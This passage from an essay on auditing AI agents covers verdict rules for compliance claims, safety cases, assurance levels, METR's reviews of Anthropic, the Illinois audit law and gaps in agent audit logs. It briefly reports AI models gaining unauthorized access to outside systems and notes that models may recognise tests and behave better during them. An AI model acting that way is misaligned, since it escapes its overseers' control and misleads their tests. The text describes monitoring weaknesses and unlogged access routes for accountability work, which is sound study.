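3. The records needed to settle it, which the examiner must be able to obtain, and who writes each one.
4. The decision rule, meaning how the examiner will get from the records to a verdict.

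The claim "Our agent is safe" is too vague to test against a log. An examiner needs to know who wrote each record and who could have changed it, because both affect how far the record can be trusted.

The examiner then reaches one of three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records show that an action the agent took within the claim's scope violated the policy. To treat a missing grant as a violation, the examiner also needs a complete log of the grants that could have covered the action. The claim is *supported* if the evidence shows that the records captured every action within its scope and that all those actions complied. In all other cases the claim is *undecidable*, and the examiner names the missing record.

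Nian and colleagues' result about missing fields concerns whether an examiner can judge compliance from a log's entries. A claim about every action in a month also needs evidence that no action is missing from the records. Zhao applies the same approach to other claims companies commonly make.

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Run records that identify the model, tool definitions and controls, matched to the versions in force | Whether documentation of the model covers the controls around it |
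| "Every external action is logged." | Reconciliation with an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded route |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Signatures and a hash chain checked against an outside checkpoint, and a second record to test completeness | Events that no second record covers, and whether the log is really tamper-proof |
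| "Our evaluation shows that the agent catches excessive permissions." | Results for each data source, compared with a trivial method, for a named version | Whether the results carry over to a new deployment |

Zhao illustrates the last of these with a benchmark from the same research group. It scores methods for spotting agents that have more permissions than their task needs, on a scale from 0 to 1. One set of rules scored 0.654 over 1,187 configurations, but a buyer would learn very little from that overall score alone. A method that flagged every configuration scored 0.601, and the rules' scores ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 across the six data sources. On two of those sources, the rules did slightly worse than flagging everything.

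### The March email case

Zhao applies the method to five sets of evidence in a constructed email case. Because the case is constructed, it can show how the reasoning works but not how often real firms would face each situation. The examiner tests whether all the external emails with attachments that the agent sent in March complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under that policy, before the agent sends such an email, a signed-in person must approve a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint.

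| State | What the examiner has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration, and no records of emails | The March claim is undecidable |
| B | Matching harness, server and gateway records for email tx-19 | This email complied |
| C | A click in the chat window and a delivery for email tx-23, with no grant in a complete server log | This email violated P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
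| D | A harness entry for email tx-31 that names no grant, and a gap in the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| E | A valid signed log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

In **State A**, the examiner has only the agent's configuration. The settings let the agent email any address, although its task involves a single outside lawyer, and they include an approval step. The examiner can learn from them what the agent could do, and might well recommend a tighter limit. The settings don't show what the agent sent in March.

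**In State B, three records agree.** The user approved a grant for the right recipient and attachment before the gateway delivered the email, and the fingerprint the gateway computed matches. This establishes the claim for only this email, so the examiner would have to check every other delivery in March the same way.

**State C: a click but no grant.** The email to the press address has only a click in the chat window, recorded by the agent's own interface. P-7 accepts only a grant. Because P-7 allows people to approve emails in advance, the finding depends on the server's log being complete for the whole period in which a valid grant could have been issued, not just the minute before sending.

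The finding is also narrow. The user may have wanted the email to go out and believed the click was enough. If the firm had written a policy that accepted clicks, the same records might have supported the opposite finding.

**State D: a lost server log.** The surviving records contain no grant for tx-31, but the lost hour of the server's log may have held one, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. Zhao would have the examiner report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

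This rule gives a dishonest operator a reason to lose records, because "undecidable" looks better than "contradicted". Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the evidence needed to test a claim. A customer's contract could treat an undecidable result as a failure whenever the operator was responsible for keeping the missing record.

**State E.** The log shows three emails and the gateway shows four. The harness's signed, hash-chained log passes verification. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The fourth email has no matching grant, but this does not contradict the claim, which covers only emails that the agent sent. If the gateway had recorded which software submitted each message, the examiner could probably have determined which explanation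 was right. Because nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint, the examiner also cannot rule out that someone rewrote the whole chain, including the three entries that verify.

The overall verdict is "contradicted", because the email to the press is enough by itself. The two unresolved emails cannot change that.

### Approvals tied to an action's arguments

The grant in Zhao's case specifies a recipient and an attachment, and would be much weaker evidence without those details. Suppose a user approves sending a summary to the firm's lawyer, but the server records only that the agent "may send an email". If the agent sends the summary to a journalist, the approval record is the same as if it had sent it to the lawyer. Zhao proves that if a policy requires a person to approve an action's arguments, and the independent records do not show that approval for some action, no reliable method can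 support the claim.

Companies have a similar control for payments. One person approves a payment, another makes it, and a separate record shows the approval. An agent, however, often records its own approvals. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires logs to include the action requested but does not require details such as the recipient. Zhao recommends adding these details and suggests that the gateway check for a matching grant before it delivers an email. That check would have stopped the email to the press.

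One approval can cover several actions even when approvals are tied to arguments. This matters because people who face a long series of confirmations may start to approve them automatically. Under P-7, one grant can list several documents for the same recipient, and an examiner can still match each email to it. The retailer's morning grant was looser because it set a maximum amount but named no customers. An examiner could check the €900 refund against that limit, but could not show that the manager knew who would receive the money.

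### Same records, same verdict

Zhao's proofs depend on one idea, which is that an examiner who sees the same records must give the same verdict, whatever happened. In one possible history of March, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In another, it also sends *c* without a grant, and the harness leaves *c* out of its log. An examiner who reads only the harness's log sees *a* and *b* in both cases.

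Let R(w) be the records that the examiner reads in history w, and let V be the rule that turns records into a verdict. Then:

if R(w₁) = R(w₂), then V(R(w₁)) = V(R(w₂))

The claim is true in the first history and false in the second, so "contradicted" would be wrong in the first and "supported" would be wrong in the second. A rule that never gives a wrong answer therefore has to return "undecidable" in both, whether or not the log is signed.

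An independent gateway would record *c*, so the two histories would no longer leave the same records. If the gateway identifies the agent as the sender and a complete server log contains no grant for *c*, the examiner can return "contradicted". In the first history, the examiner can return "supported" only with good reason to believe that the gateway would have recorded any email like *c*.

A claim about every email is easier to refute than to support. One authenticated violation refutes it, whatever other records show, while support requires records that would have shown any violation. If the operator's log is the only record, the verdict is "undecidable" even when the agent behaved perfectly and the log is perfect. This gives honest operators a good reason to keep a second record. Refuting a claim about missing approvals can also be difficult, because it requires a complete log of grants.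 If that log has gaps, the examiner may be unable to reach either verdict.

The proofs make these assumptions:

- The agent and the team that runs it may leave actions out of their records, but never record an action that the agent did not take.
- Independent writers, such as the gateway and the authorization server, record accurately what passes through them, and the agent's team cannot alter or forge their records.
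- An approval recorded for a signed-in account came from the account's holder.
- A complete record holds every event of its kind for its period.

Each of these can fail in practice. A harness can log events that never happened, as Dai and colleagues demonstrated, and someone with a stolen password could enter a false approval. Such failures mainly weaken a verdict of "contradicted", because the apparent violation might never have happened. They do not make "supported" easier to justify, because they only add to the possible histories that could have produced the same records.

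The assumption about independent writers may be the hardest to accept. In the email case, all three logs come from the same firm, though different teams run the systems. This may be good enough for the firm's directors checking on the team that runs the agent, but it is less convincing to a customer. An auditor following the PCAOB's approach would treat all three logs as company-produced and test each one.

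The proofs also establish only necessary conditions for support, not sufficient ones. No one has yet tested how well examiners do with the method. Zhao suggests planting known violations in a complete set of records, then deleting fields or whole records and re-signing the shortened log. Researchers could then measure how often examiners reach the correct verdict, how often they report a violation that the records do not establish, and how long each check takes.

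### Objections

Auditors usually test a sample and tolerate small errors, whereas Zhao sets both practices aside. A sample fits badly with a claim about every email. If a fraction p of the emails broke the policy, the chance that a random sample of n emails contains none of them is about:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the agent sent 3,000 emails in March and three of them had no grant, a violation rate p of 0.001. A random sample of 60 would miss all three about 94% of the time. If all 60 were clean, the auditor could conclude only, with about 95% confidence, that fewer than 150 of the 3,000 emails (5%) broke the policy.

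Sampling may often be unnecessary, though. The PCAOB suggests testing every item when an auditor can automate the test, and a program can match 3,000 deliveries to a list of grants in seconds. Examiners will still need samples where a person has to read each email.

Materiality is harder to reconcile with Zhao's rule. Under ISAE 3000, an examiner asks whether the firm complied in all material respects, so one late approval among 3,000 emails might not prevent a favourable conclusion. Under Zhao's rule, that approval contradicts the claim. A claim that at least 99.5% of the emails complied would still be true, but it would also allow fifteen violations, one of which could be a confidential document sent to a journalist. A better claim would allow a few late approvals but no emails to unapproved recipients. The customers should have a say in such limits, since they bear the harm.

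Small operators can reasonably object to the cost. Writing a precise claim takes little work, but a second record requires engineering, and examiners charge for their time. The expense recurs because a verdict on version 3 of a policy in March does not cover version 4 in April, or a new model the vendor installs in between. Operators can save money by matching records automatically every day and having the examiner test the matching program. They can also buy limited assurance, although its weaker wording may not satisfy a customer with a lot at stake.

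A firm can also get a good verdict by narrowing its claim. The March claim leaves out emails without attachments, so an agent could paste a confidential document into the body of a message without breaking P-7. The IAASB tells examiners to consider whether a client is leaving out more important activities with worse results, who chose the criteria, and whether the client wants to use the examiner's name inappropriately. Criteria written for a single engagement are unsuitable if they would mislead the intended users. These safeguards depend on the judgment of an examiner whom the client may be paying. Zhao's worksheet helps by keeping the firm's original statement beside the version the examiner tested, so customers can see what was removed.

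Finally, some rules depend on meaning, and Zhao's method does not cover them. For example, no log field can show whether an email "discloses nothing that could identify a customer". *Agentic process evidence* likewise excludes from its automatic checks any claim that an engine cannot check by comparing two fields, such as a claim that a code change matches a written requirement.

Traditional assurance is more useful here because it allows for judgment, as long as different examiners would reach reasonably consistent results. An examiner could define what counts as identifying information, have two people separately read the same 200 emails, and report how often they agreed. Close agreement would make a conclusion about those emails credible, although the examiner could not vouch for every email outside that set. If the readers often disagreed, the criterion would be too vague, and the firm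 would have to rewrite its claim before anyone could test it.

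## Safety cases and outside examination of AI companies

Zhao's March claim was about emails the agent had already sent, so the right records could settle it. Companies also make claims about the future, such as "this agent is safe enough to deploy" or "our monitoring would catch a serious failure". A log of past events cannot settle these. An agent that made no improper refunds in March may never have dealt with a customer who pushed hard for one. If monitoring raised no alarm, there may have been no serious failure, or the monitoring may have missed one.

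To judge the claim about monitoring, an examiner could use several kinds of evidence:

- **Tests.** The examiner plants failures and counts how many the monitoring catches.
- **Design analysis.** The examiner works out which of the agent's actions reach the monitor and which could bypass it.
- **Configuration.** The settings show whether the monitor covers every agent and what triggers an alert.
- **Staff interviews.** Staff explain who reads the alerts and what happens on a Sunday night.
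- **Observed procedures.** The examiner watches staff handle an alert, since people don't always do what they describe.
- **Operating history.** Past failures, and the time each took to find, show how the monitoring has worked so far. Logs supply much of this, along with complaints and incident reports.

Tests are often the most revealing evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a pilot stress test, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Operating history can also reveal weaknesses. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a gap in the classifiers that screen for help with chemical and biological weapons. The gap went unnoticed for eleven months, as a security blogger points out in *Anthropic's August 2026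 Risk Report* (2026). During such a gap, a log without alerts does not show that there was no misuse.

### How to build a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

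A company writing a safety case for an agent would go through these steps:

1. State the top claim, including the system, its use, the period and how much harm counts as acceptable.
2. Divide the top claim into sub-claims that somebody can check.
3. Write down the argument, meaning the reason why the sub-claims, if true, would make the top claim true.
4. Attach evidence to each sub-claim.
5. Record the reasons for doubt, which specialists call defeaters. The company answers each one or leaves it visibly open.

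Companies can easily neglect the third step. Even if every sub-claim is true and well supported, the top claim may be false because the list omits something.

Anthropic's report is close to a safety case on the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. One of the argument's eight main claims is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Its four sub-claims draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the current models, and the results of alignment tests. Anthropic also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, which could make the test results less reliable.

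### A small safety case for refunds

Suppose the retailer wants its agent to issue refunds of up to €100 without a manager's approval. Its top claim is that, from June to November, the agent's improper refunds will cost sellers no more than €10,000 in any month. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The argument covers ordinary mistakes separately from a serious fault, such as an update that makes the agent refund everyone who asks. About 500 customers a month ask for refunds they are not owed. Staff wrote 600 test conversations in which a customer makes such a request, and the agent refused every time. By the formula used for the sample of March emails, an agent that wrongly granted 0.5% of these requests would pass all 600 tests only about 5% of the time. The retailer can therefore be about 95% confident that the error rate is at most 0.5%, provided the tests resemble real conversations.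 At that rate, the agent would grant an average of 2.5 improper refunds a month, costing at most €250.

For a serious fault, the retailer relies on a limit at the payment company, which accepts no more than €4,000 in refunds a day from the agent. If staff stop the agent within two days, the monthly total is:

€250 + (2 × €4,000) = €8,250

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Where logs enter | Recorded doubt |
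|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot refund more than €100 at a time or €4,000 a day | The payment company's settings, and attempts to exceed both limits | The payment company's log shows that it refused the attempts | The agent may find an old payment key that has no limits |
| The agent rarely grants an improper refund | The 600 test conversations | The harness's log shows what the agent did in each test | Real customers may be more inventive than the staff who wrote the tests |
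| Staff would stop a faulty agent within two days | Alert settings, interviews and an unannounced drill | The alerts read the harness's log, so staff also compare it with the payment company's list every night | The drill took place on a Tuesday, not over a holiday |
| The agent in use is the one that staff tested | Configuration records for each release | Each entry names the model and the software version | The vendor may change the model without changing its name |

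Logs contribute to all four sub-claims, but none of the four rests on logs alone.

Setting out the argument makes it easier to find weak points. The total loss depends far more on the daily limit and on how fast staff react than on the €100 limit, which looks like the main safeguard. If staff took three days to react, the loss could reach €12,250 and the top claim would be false. The calculation also assumes at most one serious fault a month and only one refund per improper request. Nothing in the table rules out a customer talking the agent into three €100 refunds on the same order.

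Somebody has to choose the limit, because no evidence can show that €10,000 is the right one. The sellers bear the loss here, so they have a good claim to be consulted.

### Do safety cases make systems safer?

The best-known failure of a safety case concerned the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. The manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up the aircraft's safety case over the previous few years. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, concluded that the work had been a missed opportunity to find the design flaws behind the fire. Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over thirty years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm it. The manufacturer left many hazards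 unresolved, and the firm acting as independent adviser endorsed the work without having read the manufacturer's reports.

An AI company may face similar pressure. Once it has announced a launch date or its engineers depend on a model, the staff who write the safety case know which answer their colleagues want. Anthropic's August report covered February to July, when models it assessed were already in use, although the company also describes a review it conducts before using a model internally.

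Even without such pressure, people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, makes this criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe. In the refund example, the staff who want to launch the agent also wrote the 600 test conversations. Paying outsiders for every improper refund they could obtain would be a better test.

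Supporters of safety cases can reply that recording doubts is meant to counter this bias. A written argument also gives critics specific claims to challenge, which a bare decision to launch does not. But criticism helps only if the critic is competent and someone will act on it. Anthropic's report includes a review by the company's own model, Claude. That review may catch mistakes, but it is hardly independent.

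There is little evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Leveson notes that most of the literature consists of opinions or explanations of how to write a safety case. *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017), a report for NASA, draws on more than fifty sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners to set out the evidence for and against seven claimed benefits. Literature surveys and interviews can collect experience, but they cannot show that systems with safety cases have fewer accidents than similar systems without them.

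Comparing safety with and without safety cases would be difficult, because serious accidents are rare and governments often introduce safety cases alongside other reforms. After the Piper Alpha disaster, for example, Britain also moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator, so any later improvement has more than one possible cause.

The lack of evidence is a reason for caution, but the alternatives to safety cases also have problems. A fixed checklist works best when people already know how a technology fails, and they have had only a few years to learn this about AI agents. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter and easier to understand, not abandoned, and suggested renaming them "risk cases". The existence of a safety case is very weak evidence that a system is safe, but an examiner can use a good one to decide where to look.

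*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a more basic objection about the most capable models. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too imprecise to verify or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and a model may have learned in training to do well on existing tests. She would prefer outside investigators to form their own hypotheses and look for evidence, as scientists do, instead of checking a company's structured argument.

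This objection is much weaker for the refund agent, because the retailer can define an improper refund and count how many occur. But the examiner has no comparable count for a claim like "this model would not resist being shut down", and the neat structure of a safety case could make the evidence look stronger than it is.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An outside examiner's conclusion depends heavily on what the company lets them see. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. Their proposal covers "frontier" AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best. An auditor would verify the developer's claims about safety and security and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards.

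| Level | Access and scope | Confidence it supports | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly information that the company provides about a particular system | The system has the stated properties, if the company's information is right | The best existing practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and a broader look at the company | Conclusions cover risks across the company and depend less on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
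| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Higher than AAL-2, but the auditor still cannot rule out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to test whether the company is deceiving the auditor | The auditor can rule out deception that would matter to the conclusion | Not yet feasible |

Auditors' access could include a model's internal workings, records of its training, the company's use of computing power, board papers and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues want this access to grow with the scope of the audit and the level of assurance. To protect trade secrets, a company could show its most sensitive material to a few auditors on its own premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

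The upper levels address a larger version of the problem of missing log entries. An auditor who reads only the documents a company has selected cannot tell whether it left out a bad test result or an entire unreleased model. An AAL-1 audit may still be useful, because many failures are honest mistakes, but its readers need to know that it relies on the company being honest.

An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. In the refund example, a new model would invalidate the result of the 600 test conversations, but the payment company's daily limit would still apply.

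Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI companies and could gain from more demand for audits. The levels describe access and confidence in theory, but they would also need a track record showing that audits at higher levels find more problems.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's reviews of Anthropic are a useful test of how much outside examination adds, because METR has had different amounts of access at different times. In October 2026, METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's August report on misalignment. By then, Anthropic had raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

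Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material that the public version left out. They did not interview staff, inspect the monitoring system or run new tests, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review or veto its publication, but made no redactions. After feedback from the company, METR changed some wording and improved some of its methodology, but kept its conclusions.

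METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A more capable model could remove this reason for confidence, and Anthropic would then need better evidence about its safeguards and training.

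Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if one arose. A rating of "low" can still be right despite these criticisms, just as the retailer's daily limit keeps losses small even if nobody can show that the agent is reliable.

Examples in the internal version, withheld from the public report, led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public report relies partly on monitoring for its claim that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm, so its readers had reason to be more confident in that claim than METR was. They cannot judge how much more because they cannot see the examples.

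METR had already assessed a conclusion separately from the evidence for it in May, when it reviewed another part of an Anthropic report published in February (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development was very low. Part of its evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and the breadth and framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

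METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because its own evaluations suggested that the model could not do research in important fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating such a field. An examiner who only checked Anthropic's argument would have missed this evidence, so the example supports Cotra's case for investigators who gather their own.

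### More access, but fewer published details

METR saw much more for a later assessment. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR spent from 12 August to 29 October examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and talked to researchers. It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

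The private version of the August report was again less reassuring than the public one. The public version stated that AI was making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but left out how close it was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

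Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to develop AI faster. This is a serious argument, since publishing them might speed up the development that worries METR.

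Cotra argued in September for publishing as much of the evidence as possible, while accepting that some redactions are unavoidable. If evaluators publish only a verdict, other scientists cannot tell a careful investigation from a friendly one, and rival companies cannot learn which safety practices work. METR's description of what it could and could not discuss is a partial remedy, because readers can see where they are relying on its judgment.

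Outside examination can help even before the examiner starts work. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while collecting material for METR, staff found transcripts that the company already had but the search had missed, and that these contained a fourth incident.

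### Independence and payment

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

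Anthropic has since changed the terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published a month after Gyges's essay, announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and stated that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine. The team has six researchers, with company laptops and office space, according to Sizov (2026) in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic Allows Independent Researchers to Look "Under the Hood"*. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models, whereas under the terms of the November assessment it could redact any non-public information. METR can publicly state whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

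The new terms address the objection about the veto well, but they do not make METR a regulator. Six people is also a small number for a company of Anthropic's size, and close daily contact may strengthen the social ties that Gyges warns about. But an outsider who avoids all contact with AI companies will struggle to understand their systems or know what to ask for. Personal ties are a reason to want several evaluators with different backgrounds, and Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

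A more general problem arises when a company chooses and pays its auditor, because an auditor who reports bad news may lose next year's fee to someone more agreeable. Financial auditors work under the same arrangement, but the PCAOB inspects them, and AI auditors have no equivalent oversight body.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, use standard contracts, and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also call for an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to withdraw accreditation, and for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. One option would be to fund audits through a levy on developers and have a public body choose the auditor. The auditor would then have less reason to fear displeasing the developer, although it would depend on the public body instead.

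### Laws that require an outside audit

A company can withdraw access that it grants voluntarily. Illinois now has a law that requires outside audits, SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that large frontier developers must hire an independent third party for an annual audit, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The requirement covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that develop models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

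The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal compliance controls. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of such models. The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer must also publish a redacted copy with a summary. A developer that fails to have the audit done can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

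California and New York also regulate large AI developers, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that neither requires independent audits. Their laws require companies to publish their safety practices and report incidents. No outsider has to check whether staff follow those practices, and a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting deadline starts when the developer learns enough to believe that an incident occurred. Anthropic did not find its fourth incident, which dated from January, until August. An auditor who assesses internal controls can ask how the company searches for incidents and whether that search would have found this one.

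Other laws require audits in related areas. Cooley (2026) compares the Illinois law to the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and to a South Carolina law on designing services for children. The EU AI Act will require an outside body to assess some high-risk systems before sale, such as certain biometric ones, but lets providers assess most Annex III systems themselves. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic has signed, is a pledge rather than a law, and commits companies to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

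The Illinois audit checks compliance, and much of what a developer must comply with is its own safety framework, the document that sets out its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what it will do about them. A company could therefore pass the audit by following a framework with badly chosen thresholds. METR's reviews assessed whether the risk was actually low, which is harder to establish. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a broader audit of model risks and mitigations, so auditors and developers may disagree about the scope.

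An auditor's independence also depends on how people interpret the law. According to Crowell & Moring, the law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. This presumably allows the audit fee, since the developer has to hire the auditor, so payment still puts pressure on the auditor.

It is not clear who will do the audits. The CCIA, a technology industry association, has argued that there is not yet a credible group of independent auditors, according to Tech Jack Solutions. The Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but those come mostly from financial auditing and do not cover how to judge whether a model's safeguards work. Supporters can reply that a legal duty creates demand for auditors, who have until 2028 to prepare. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit first.

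The law will not help the sellers in the refund dispute, because it applies to the companies that develop the largest models, not to a retailer that runs an agent built on one. Sellers who want an independent test of the retailer's safety case would have to ask for that right in their contracts.

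## How much real records leave out or get wrong

Anyone who examines the retailer's agent for the sellers will probably start with the log that the retailer's harness wrote. The four positions differ first on whether to accept such a log as complete and true. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compared records with outside evidence and found gaps even where nobody seems to have been hiding anything.

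A record can be wrong for different reasons, and an examiner would look for each in a different way.

| Cause | What happens | How an examiner could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental loss | A bug or an outage stops an entry from reaching the log | Perform known actions and look for their entries, or compare the log with a second record |
| Design omission | The developers chose not to record something | Read the documentation or the source code |
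| Deliberate falsification | Someone leaves out, changes or invents an entry in order to mislead | Compare the log with a record that this person cannot edit |

A missing entry looks the same whatever the cause, so a gap alone is poor evidence of dishonesty.

### The gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can find and summarise a company's documents. According to Microsoft's documentation, its audit records list all the files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed to answer a request. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found an exception by asking Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it. Copilot produced the summary, but the audit log did not show that it had opened the file.

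Korman noticed the fault by chance while testing a product that uses the log, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*. A departing employee could have exploited it to read confidential files without the log naming them. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and scheduled a full fix for 17 August, but told Korman it did not plan to inform customers. In a retest described in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), the audit record listed the files Copilot had consulted.

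The fault may have lasted for a year or more. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had described it at a security conference in August 2024. Nothing in Korman's account suggests that anyone at Microsoft meant to hide the accesses, although the article's headline says Copilot "falsified" the logs. The loss seems accidental, but a user could exploit it on purpose.

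Nobody has published how many records the fault affected. Pistachio argues that any company using Copilot before 18 August probably has an incorrect log. The way Korman found the fault suggests it was not rare, but one person's tests cannot establish how common it was. The OECD's incident entry, *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), mentions no specific harm. That is only slightly reassuring, because a company would normally look for misuse in the same log.

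A second Microsoft product, Copilot Studio, which lets companies build their own agents, had a similar problem. In August 2025, researchers at the monitoring company Datadog created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. They waited 24 hours, then compared the log with Microsoft's list of the events it should contain. Four types of event were missing, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026). An intruder with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, switched off the recording of its conversations and published the new version without any of these changes being logged.

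Microsoft had fixed all four by early October. In November, two of them were missing again. By March 2026 those two still appeared only some of the time, and Microsoft's engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog sells tools that analyse these logs, so it has an interest in the subject, but its test is easy to repeat. The test is worth repeating regularly because a fix may not last.

Other gaps in these logs are deliberate. The Copilot audit record identifies each message by number but leaves out its text. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* describes this as a design choice and points to a separate tool for retrieving the text. An undated Microsoft training page adds that the records do not identify the user's device or cover Copilot in Teams meetings when transcripts are off. There are good privacy reasons to keep conversations out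 of a log that many administrators can read. An examiner can learn about these omissions from the documentation before relying on the log, whereas the documentation indicated that the file missing from Korman's log would be recorded.

### What harnesses leave out

The Microsoft cases show that gaps occur in products that many companies use, but not how often. The best source so far for rates is *Hearsay*, by Dai and colleagues, which found that only the harness wrote the record in each of sixteen agent frameworks. Three keep an append-only audit log, and one of those adds a checksum that it computes itself. The other thirteen either keep no lasting audit log or rewrite past entries in normal use.

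Language models made these judgments from each framework's source code and had to quote the file and line behind each one. A model from a second company reached the same judgment on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks. People checked some of the models' other judgments but none of these. Four of the frameworks had seen almost no development in the past year. All sixteen have public source code, so the finding does not cover closed products or companies that add their own gateway.

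To see what the records contain, the researchers ran five of the harnesses on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated faults from real incidents, and six came from a standard benchmark. Each harness attempted each task twice, with a seven-minute limit. There were 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 84 with GPT-5.5, which was used on only three of the harnesses. A program outside the harness recorded all the messages between the harness and the model, the processes that started, and the files that changed.

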